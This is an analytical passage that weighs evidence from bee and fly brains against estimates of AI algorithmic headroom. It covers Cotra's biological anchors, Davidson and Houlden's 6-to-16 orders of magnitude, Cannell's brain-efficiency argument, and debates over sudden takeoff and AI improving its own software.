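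In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a small network to generate the connections between the modules of a larger one that had to remember strings of ones and zeros. As the strings got longer, the number of trained parameters hardly grew, whereas it grew steadily when they trained the connections directly. The networks with generated connections also withstood random damage better when their modules were small, but some of them were slow to start learning.

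In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) used "genomes" of 54 numbers to grow small networks that balance a pole on a moving cart, then let the networks learn by changing their connections during the task. Of 50,000 random genomes, 95% produced poor controllers. Learning raised the average score of those networks by only 2 points out of a possible 500, even though the team picked the best learning settings for each one. It raised the scores of one group of fairly competent networks by 61 points, and it helped competent networks adjust when the physics suddenly changed. The task is very simple, but the result supports Zador's view that learning works best on top of wiring that is already good.

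### What bees have to learn

Bees clearly learn some things they could not have inherited. In experiments, they have learned to add one when shapes are blue and to push a blue tab to free a red tab, tasks their ancestors never faced. In ordinary life, a forager must learn which flowers have nectar this week and how to get from them to her hive, because both change too quickly for evolution to encode them in her genes.

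The ability to learn these things is also inherited. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a genome encodes both an animal's built-in expectations and its learning mechanisms. In the fly's smell circuit, evolution supplied everything except the weakening of some synapses after a shock.

By a rough count, the trials in a bee experiment also seem to supply only a small part of the information behind the bee's ability. The bee learns from each trial whether her choice was right, which is at most one bit. The 100 trials in the arithmetic experiment therefore gave her at most 100 bits of feedback about the rule, while her genome holds up to 460 million. A hundred bits are plenty to pick out one rule from many that she can already represent, but far too few to build a visual system.

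However, the pictures also carry information, and a forager has seen a lot of the world before she reaches the maze, so we can't attribute everything she knows beforehand to evolution. Raising bees without patterned light and then counting how many trials they need would help separate what they inherit from what they learn in early life.

So far, efficient learning has also been harder to compress than finished skills. Medvid and colleagues note that Palm and others tried to pass a network's learning rules through a genomic bottleneck, with poor results. If insects have an unusually good learning algorithm that fits into a small genome, these experiments have not yet produced anything like it.

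### Pretraining, training or a prompt?

How efficient a bee's learning looks next to an AI system's depends on which part of the system's training we compare with her life. We could treat evolution as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, and the bee's life as a shorter stage of training that follows. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) lists evolutionary "pre-training" as the brain's counterpart to the large datasets of artificial networks. Zador similarly suggests that supervised learning (training on labeled examples) could just as well be called "supervised evolution". A network that starts from random weights has to acquire through training what an animal gets from both evolution and learning.

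The main weakness of the analogy between evolution and pretraining is that a pretrained model passes on all its weights, while an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. This is a serious problem for comparisons with people, but less so for bees, whose genome is nearly large enough to encode their brain's wiring.

We could instead compare evolution to the engineers who choose a network's design and training method, and the bee's life to the whole of training, but this probably overstates how much the bee learns in her lifetime. It implies that she goes from nothing to foraging within a few weeks on her own experience, which would make her a remarkably efficient learner. However, a well-designed network with random weights usually can't do anything useful before training, whereas spiders can hunt straight away.

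A third option is Shor's comparison with a language model learning from its prompt. A bee doesn't pass on what it learned to the next generation, just as a model doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation. A fly's synapses change when it learns, while a model's weights stay the same as it reads a prompt, but this difference matters little for counting examples. If the bee's trials are like a prompt, the fair comparison is with a language model that has seen 100 examples of a task in its prompt, and language models often need fewer than that.

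The prompt analogy seems to fit the laboratory tasks best, because they take a few hours and build on skills the bee already has. Learning to find her way around the countryside is more like an extra stage of training, because it takes days and the memories last. Either way, the 100 trials don't include the large amount of preparation that comes first.

### How much computation did evolution use?

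Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimates how much computation went into evolving animal brains. It multiplies the time since neurons appeared, about 600 million years or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals' brains typically performed per second. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one was as simple as a nematode (a tiny roundworm), whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

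Cotra used this number as a cautious estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI, and meant it to be far too high. Developers with enough computation to repeat evolution would probably get something as intelligent as people, and a good training method should need much less. During evolution, animal populations weren't kept small to save computation, and natural selection works slowly because luck often decides which animals survive. Training ResNet-12 took about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which, by Cotra's estimate, all the nervous systems on Earth performed in less than a billionth of a second.

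The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the computation done by neurons. Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that simulated animals also need a world to see, eat and escape from, and simulating it takes computation too. Minecraft needs around 500 billion FLOP/s, which is negligible compared with 10²⁵, but simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might take more than any existing supercomputer can provide. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, so the error could be negligible or many orders of magnitude.

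Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to set a firmer limit using energy. They say they assumed that life turned the sunlight reaching Earth into computation as efficiently as a human brain or body does, which gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. But these limits seem too low for that method. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.7 × 10³³ joules over 10¹⁶ seconds. A 20-watt brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so the limit should be nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about a million times higher than theirs and too high to tighten Cotra's estimate. Either they counted only a tiny share of the sunlight or their draft contains a mistake.

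The uncertainty matters little for Cotra's forecast, which gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the forecast would hardly change if it used only the anchor based on the human brain. The uncertainty matters much more for insects. If we count all of evolution as a bee's training, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ times the computation her brain performs in her lifetime. Counting all of it is unreasonable, since evolution was also producing every other animal, but nobody knows what share to count.

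### Which kind of efficiency do insects show?

Insects provide the same evidence about inference compute whether their skills are inherited or learned. A bee may inherit the ability to recognize a flower, but its neurons still have to do the computation each time. Insects can therefore show how little computation a skill needs once a good network for it has been found. On the picture-matching task, though, the bee had no clear advantage over a machine.

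We can learn almost nothing about training compute from insects, because evolution's share of it could be anywhere from negligible to astronomical. Insects do provide some evidence about sample efficiency, because they show that a learner with the right preparation can pick up a new rule in 100 trials or fewer. AI models with enough preparation can do this too. To show that insects learn by better algorithms, we would need to compare a bee with a machine that started out knowing about as much.

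## How much algorithmic headroom do estimates give AI, and do insects change them?

One of the most detailed estimates of headroom is that AI software could still become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) after AI learns to do its own research. The range comes from a calculation about human learning and a list of factors that are mostly guesses. It uses no evidence about insects, which leaves open whether such evidence would change any of the numbers.

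### From human learning to 16 orders of magnitude

The estimate comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper by Davidson and Houlden (2025) for the research group Forethought. They imagine an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times faster. They then ask how much further software, which includes training data as well as algorithms, could improve before reaching its "effective limits".

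They start with how much computation a person needs to become an expert. A human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). They assume the developer trains its AI researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by 2030. They also assume the finished AI gets as much research done per FLOP as a human expert. Under these assumptions, the AI needs 10,000 times as much computation as the person to reach the same level, or four orders of magnitude more.

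Davidson and Houlden widen the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude, and uncertainty about the brain is enough to justify that range. If the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, 30 years of human learning would take 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Much higher estimates would eliminate the gap. If every human neuron needed the 9.2 billion operations per second of the first deep network that imitated a rat neuron, those 30 years would take about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 80 times as much as training the AI.

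The rest of the headroom is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning, which Davidson and Houlden estimate by multiplying seven factors.

| Why learning could beat a human's | Possible gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | A rule for language models, applied to brains |
| People spend little time learning what the job needs | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Eight hours of study a day at most, then a guess |
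| The material could be much better | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Brains have physical constraints that computers lack | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Changes like those that make some people smarter could go further | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Copies of an AI could share information directly | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
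| **All seven** | | **4 to 14** | |

Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the factors may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 between the AI and a person gives a total of 6 to 16.

Some of the guesses have good reasons behind them, but the specific numbers don't. For example, a synapse changes in response to what happens near it, while the standard way of training an artificial network calculates how every weight affected the result. An artificial network can also use the same weights in many places, which a brain can't do. But as Davidson and Houlden say, nobody knows whether such differences are worth a factor of 3 or 100.

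The largest factor, and the one with the most calculation behind it, is the ratio of training data to parameters. In 2022 DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute when it gets about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden count a human brain's synapses as 10¹⁴ parameters and its experience as one data point per second, or 10⁹ in 30 years. By DeepMind's rule, the brain should get two million times as much data. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that if the rule applied to brains, a network with fewer parameters and more data could perform as well with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

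That would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was far less capable than a person, so either the brain's learning algorithm is more than 10,000 times as efficient as GPT-3's, or a rule about language models doesn't hold for brains. Nobody has shown that the rule does hold for brains, so this factor is hardly more reliable than the guesses.

The three factors about data account for 2 to 8.5 of the estimate's 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The other four, which involve the brain's algorithms or teamwork, account for 2 to 5.5. The headroom therefore comes largely from better training data, whereas the argument from insect brains is about better algorithms.

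The estimate also depends on the size of the training run it starts from. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rougher note, assumes a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10²⁸ and arrives at 9 to 15 orders of magnitude of headroom. The tenfold larger training run adds one order of magnitude to the middle of the estimate, although the best possible software is the same in both cases.

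Davidson and Houlden mean that a developer could get much more capability from the same computation. They expect reductions in the computation needed to train the same AI to run out well before a factor of 10¹⁶, which would leave only 10¹² FLOP. The $10,000 graphics chip in Carlsmith's report performs that many in a hundredth of a second.

### How fast software has improved so far

Past progress shows whether gains of this size would be unusual. Researchers usually measure that progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the compute needed falls 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year.

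Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter. The reviewer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is poor because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some studies fit a trend to a handful of models, and one of these trends was 30,000-fold a year. Others assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the reviewer's earlier estimate as much as nine times too high.

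A simpler comparison implies that algorithmic efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Even if the rate is right, it may not come from better algorithms. At tenfold a year, software would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The two models have fairly similar designs, so the reviewer thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their data heavily, pay billions of dollars for material aimed at particular skills, and train models on the output of other models. DistilBERT, an early model trained this last way, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher, just as a count of 100 maze trials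 for a bee excludes the bee's evolution.

Another explanation is that a few algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the review discusses, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be over 20,000-fold, but that extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers and DeepMind's rule about data.

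*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar results. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut a small language model's compute by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer itself saves a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but much less in small models. An insect brain is a very small network, so even an excellent insect algorithm might be a poor guide to what works in a network a thousand times larger.

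The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), cites estimates for particular benchmarks ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

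Bee brains might be more informative about the price of using AI than about training compute, because price reflects the computation a finished model uses. But price also depends on chips and profit margins. Roodman and Bye say that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computation has, which implies that the price of computation falls about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in AI's price by 1.5 leaves nearly ninefold for software, smaller margins and everything else.

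The price of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this happens because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. We would also expect a slowdown if the easy savings on a fixed task run out, as Davidson and Houlden predict. Under either explanation, the slowdown doesn't show how far the price can eventually fall.

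### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast from biological anchors depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. A 2025 review by John Crox, which uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that the actual rate is 3.0 times a year. Over ten years, algorithms would become about 14 times as efficient at Cotra's rate and 59,000 times as efficient at Crox's.

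Other errors were smaller. Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but ignored the growing length of training runs. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the forecast, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

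Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received less attention than any other part of the model. The main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. The required compute had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on the broad abilities of transformative AI. But later research found that measured progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

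On Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that social pressure had kept the forecast close to what people found reasonable. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, replied that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only usable one at the time. The commenter answered that Cotra later shortened the forecast through several other changes, so there had been room to adjust it. The exchange doesn't establish why Cotra rounded down, but a more typical rate from that study would still have been much too slow.

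Cotra also estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noticed that this figure relied on comparisons such as those of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however good AI algorithms were. Shor's comparison of a bee with an image classifier has many problems, but it does include an AI algorithm.

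### The case that brains are already near a limit

Jacob Cannell, who works on machine learning, argues that human brains are already about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be. If so, AI would have little room to improve once it matched them. Cannell makes the physical part of this argument in *Brain Efficiency*.

Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Cannell argues that a synapse performs something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision, and that doing this with electric charge takes about 100,000 charged particles, because fewer would be too noisy. At the rate the brain's synapses work, the minimum is 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes about as much again. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so on this account it is within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit.

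Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Forethought's note leads to a similar figure. It assumes that a low-precision FLOP requires about ten bit erasures, so an ideal chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 10 watts achieves 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 300,000 times fewer. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an operation needs ten bit erasures or 100,000 charged particles.

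Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 doubted that brains come close to the limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel calls it very unlikely and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send one bit along its axon (output fiber). *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a direct reply to Cannell, also argues that brains are not near the limit. Cannell answers such critics by saying that the limit in question applies to conventional computers, not to exotic designs that avoid erasing information.

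Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain could be running poor algorithms. Suppose a chip uses the least energy physics allows for each comparison, but sorts a million numbers by comparing every pair. It makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million. Measuring the chip's energy per operation wouldn't reveal that it makes about 25,000 times as many comparisons as it needs to. *Brain Efficiency* says it doesn't directly address software efficiency in this sense.

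Cannell does offer some evidence about circuits. People recognize a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second, and each processing step takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only about 10 to 100 steps in a row. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop filters in their early layers like those in the brain's visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers converged on a good solution. But even a few steps can involve a lot of computation if each uses many neurons, and Cannell admits that the evidence on circuit size is less clear.

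In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell extends the argument to software, claiming that there is essentially one good way to learn, that evolution and AI researchers both found it, and that intelligence depends mostly on how much computation goes into training. Cannell also disagrees with the largest factor in Davidson and Houlden's table. A developer can spend the same computation on a brain-sized network that learns for one human lifetime or on a network 100 times smaller that learns from far more data. Cannell thinks the smaller network ends up knowing more facts, while the brain-sized one is better at reasoning about new problems. Learning from as little data as the brain does would then be a trade-off rather than a flaw.

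Commenters on that essay argued that AI doesn't need to beat the brain's efficiency to surpass people, because developers can build a machine the size of a factory. This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't become superhuman, but it doesn't answer the point about headroom, because a larger machine uses more computation instead of better algorithms.

Cannell's view allows for a good deal of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that models like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance, and it concludes that AI researchers can still learn from the brain how to make learning more efficient. The dispute is therefore mostly about the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of further improvement that Davidson and Houlden add beyond human efficiency.

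### What the bee comparison can change

The bee comparison is relevant to only one assumption in Davidson and Houlden's calculation, that an AI gets as much done per FLOP as a brain does. By the corrected central estimate, the bee used about 140 times as much computation as a small network with similar accuracy and four times as much as a larger, more accurate one. If AI researchers had a similar advantage over human researchers, training with 10²⁸ FLOP would produce an AI that needs less computation than a human brain to do the same work. AI training would then be more efficient than the gap of four orders of magnitude suggests, and the headroom would be smaller. If the bee had used less computation than the networks, that would suggest more headroom.

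Different assumptions about the bee would reverse the result. The table gives the computation per neuron, including its synapses, at which the bee and the network would be equally efficient. If the bee's neurons do less than this, the bee is more efficient.

| Share of the brain involved | Time to decide | Tie with the small network | Tie with the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5 seconds | 84 FLOP/s | 3,200 FLOP/s |
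| One-third | 1 second | 420 FLOP/s | 16,000 FLOP/s |
| 1% | 5 seconds | 2,800 FLOP/s | 106,000 FLOP/s |
| 1% | 1 second | 14,000 FLOP/s | 530,000 FLOP/s |

Shor's central estimate is 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. A very simple neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive 0.3 spikes per second would need about 300 FLOP/s. If neurons are that simple, the bee wins in every row except the first comparison with the small network. With Shor's figure, she clearly loses to the small network unless she uses 1% of her brain for one second, in which case they tie.

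The dramatic reading of the argument needs the bee to have an advantage of perhaps 1,000 times, which would mean dividing every figure in the table by 1,000. Only the bottom right figure, 530 FLOP/s, would then be above what the simplest neuron needs. So the dramatic reading would hold only if the bee decided in one second with 10,000 very simple neurons and the larger network were the fair comparison. Shah's allowance of 50 for the bee's other skills adds little, because it is largely another way of counting a small share of the brain.

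We may learn more about headroom from simulations of fly brains. Shiu's model predicted feeding behavior with point neurons, which is weak evidence that brains need little computation per neuron. If that were also true of people, human learning would take closer to 10²² FLOP than 10²⁴, and the headroom would be larger because the gap between AI training and human learning would be nearer six orders of magnitude than four. But the large cells of the human cortex are much more complicated than a fly's neurons, so the fly is a poor guide to them.

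Insects offer no evidence about the rest of the calculation, including how much better a curriculum could be than a human education, or how much copies of an AI would gain by sharing their internal states. A bee's quick learning in the maze doesn't help either, because nobody knows how much of evolution to count as the bee's training.

### From picture matching to general ability

If a bee did turn out to match pictures with 1,000 times less computation than any network needs, that would show that engineers could do one modest task far more efficiently. Davidson and Houlden's headroom is instead about how much abilities could grow with the same amount of computation. Applying the bee's saving to that headroom requires assuming that it would also hold in a network large enough to do research, but the value of an algorithm can change a lot with scale, as the transformer's did.

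Cotra's experience with AlexNet is a reason to be cautious about such inferences. Progress on one narrow vision task was a poor guide to progress on general abilities, and the error was in the direction Cotra had thought unlikely. Matching flowers and landscapes is an even narrower task. It could mislead forecasters in either direction, and the bee data don't indicate which.

We could learn about general intelligence from a bee's efficiency if all brains learn in roughly the same way. Cannell believes they do, but also thinks AI researchers have already found that way of learning, so they would have little left to learn from insects. Cannell says Yudkowsky believes brains are instead collections of specialized mechanisms. If so, there may be much room for better general algorithms, but copying a bee's mechanisms would not provide them.

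## Does the headroom make sudden gains in capability likely?

Headroom alone doesn't make sudden gains likely, because it limits how far AI can improve, not how quickly. If developers took 50 years to use up the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden estimate, progress would be slower than it is now. A sudden gain would require using up much of the headroom at once. People who expect this mostly think it would come from a discovery that replaces today's algorithms, or from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

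In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, calls a takeoff slow if the world's economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, since output growing at 3% a year takes over 20 years to double. In a sudden takeoff, output would double within a year without that earlier doubling as a warning.

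### One undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in detail that a single discovery could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, not from large language models.

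Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. People can start companies and invent sciences, so some algorithm can do these things. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is simple because the cortex repeats roughly the same unit 100 million times, starts out more or less random, and learns almost everything it knows. Even readers who doubt this about the cortex, he says, should accept that the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome. The brain also had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it could learn farming, computing and rocketry without further changes. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm has yet to be discovered.

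Byrnes guesses that training this kind of AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip, and less than a thousandth of the computation that developers used on language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 50 times less than the usual estimate for 30 years of human learning, but within the range that Carlsmith's figures allow. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips in practice. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those chips would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about three weeks.

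Byrnes thinks the discovery would then lead quickly to superintelligence. He estimates that it would take at most 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years, to get from an algorithm that seems irrelevant to one that outperforms people at nearly everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff forecast, estimates that this research would take millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate is so much lower because he thinks language models got good quickly by imitating human writing, while a brain-like algorithm would have to work everything out for itself. In his view, the hard part would be getting it to do anything useful. After that, developers could add more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

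The same reasoning works less well for insects. A bee's genome, unlike ours, is nearly large enough to list the brain's connections, so its abilities could come from many specialized circuits rather than a simple general learning algorithm.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes argues that an answer can be simple and still take people a long time to find, in response to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he gives exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize.

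A commenter on Byrnes's essay raises a better objection. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, somebody will have a weaker, less efficient version. Developers could get useful work out of that version earlier by running it on far more chips or combining it with language models. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

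Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that keeps the new AI from becoming superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of work, but still lets it be impressive. He can't think of one. The commenter suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same things, and closing that gap could take a while.

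Both sides cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. The commenter estimates that the second step takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and notes that earlier chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of 30 to 300 takes 1.5 to 2.5 years, but a company that already owns the chips wouldn't have to wait. So the large data centers that developers have built for language models are a reason to expect a faster takeoff if a new algorithm appears.

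The history of language models gives some support to the view that gains would be gradual. Measured efficiency has grown through many contributions, including better data, and even the transformer's advantage grew only as developers trained larger models. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes calls this picture of many small improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is right, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and computation, which he says a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share.

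The performance of rival designs is another reason to expect gradual progress. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as it does but not much better. Perhaps all good learning algorithms reach about the same performance, as Cannell believes, and most further gains will come from scale. But the rival designs learn from the same kind of text by the same basic method, so they might share a limit that a very different algorithm wouldn't have.

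Byrnes also expects neuroscience to speed up progress. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, he says, they can fill in the details from some 100,000 existing papers. The fly is a rough test of this idea, because its complete wiring diagram is public and its brain is far simpler than ours. So far, researchers have explained the fly's brain one circuit at a time, and the networks they built from its wiring haven't beaten ordinary ones that use a similar amount of computation. Byrnes could reply that nobody has the outline yet, or that a fly has no cortex. Still, if knowing every connection in a small brain doesn't quickly produce a better algorithm, we should doubt that the last steps will be quick for a large brain.

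### What bigger brains add

Yudkowsky's argument for sudden gains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) relies partly on how quickly our ancestors' brains grew. Within several million years they reached three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while evolution had needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to an ape's. Our brain uses about a fifth of the energy the body needs at rest, and a large head makes birth dangerous. If each addition had brought much less benefit than the last, natural selection should have stopped enlarging the brain early on. Yudkowsky infers that larger and better-organized brains kept bringing substantial benefits, and that AI could also improve rapidly in this range. He concluded that an intelligence explosion could last anywhere from years to seconds.

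Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build technology. Chimpanzees are bad at these things partly because their ancestors gained little from them. Once such abilities became useful, evolution could make large gains easily. AI developers, by contrast, have wanted useful systems all along, so they should have found the easy gains already. Byrnes's position suggests a response. If nearly all developers work on language models, they could be neglecting a better algorithm, just as evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability.

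Culture also explains part of the human jump. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so a bigger brain didn't produce modern abilities on its own. It let people pass on discoveries and add to them over generations. AI models already learn from the written record of those discoveries, so they may not get a second jump of this kind.

Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven compare brains over a much wider range of sizes in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009). A whale's brain can weigh 9 kilograms and have more than 200 billion neurons, while a bee's weighs about a milligram. Larger animals need larger neurons, partly because signals have to travel farther. Larger brains also tend to contain more copies of the same circuits, which give an animal sharper senses, more parallel processing and more memory. Chittka and Niven doubt that these additions produce new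 kinds of behavior. They think how a brain is divided into specialized parts, and how those parts connect, may matter more than its size.

People who expect gradual progress think a larger network mostly does the same things better. If ability rises smoothly with the number of circuits, a developer who keeps enlarging a network should see steady improvement. A whale with more than twice as many neurons as humans but no technology is a problem for any simple version of Yudkowsky's argument. Counting neurons in particular brain regions, as Herculano-Houzel does, might explain the difference, but then total size isn't what produces human abilities.

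People who expect a sudden jump can cite the same finding. If a large brain is mostly one circuit repeated many times, researchers only have to understand that one circuit. They could then copy it across the chips they already have and go from a small demonstration to a huge network in months. Byrnes's description of the cortex as 100 million similar units is a version of this idea.

The long history of insects is just as ambiguous. Insects have had small, capable brains for hundreds of millions of years, and none of them developed anything like human thought. One explanation is that general intelligence requires a great deal of computation as well as efficient circuits. In that case, finding the bee's algorithms would help with drones but wouldn't cause a jump in general ability. Another is that insects never had the chance to use their efficient algorithms at scale. A flying insect can't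 carry a heavy brain, and a worker bee that lives for six weeks would have little time to benefit from one. Data centers have neither problem, so on this view an insect's algorithm running on a large cluster could do something no insect ever did.

Engineers can partly test which explanation is right by enlarging a network based on an insect circuit and checking whether its advantage over ordinary networks grows or shrinks. Studying insects can't settle the question, because that experiment never happened in evolution. The engineering results so far aren't encouraging. In Senge's test of the fly's smell code, for example, the advantage disappeared when ordinary hashing was allowed as much arithmetic as a large fly network.

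### When AI improves its own software

The other route to sudden gains is for AI to do the work of AI researchers, which needs no new kind of AI. Once it can, each improvement in software provides more or better researchers, who then make the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good. That provides four times as many AI researchers, who can complete the next doubling of effort faster than the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.

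Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value and adjust it five times.

| Step in the estimate | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Measured for training image-recognition networks | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives with easy gains of its own | 1.7 |
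| Gains get harder near the limits, and software moves closer to them by 2030 | 1.2 |

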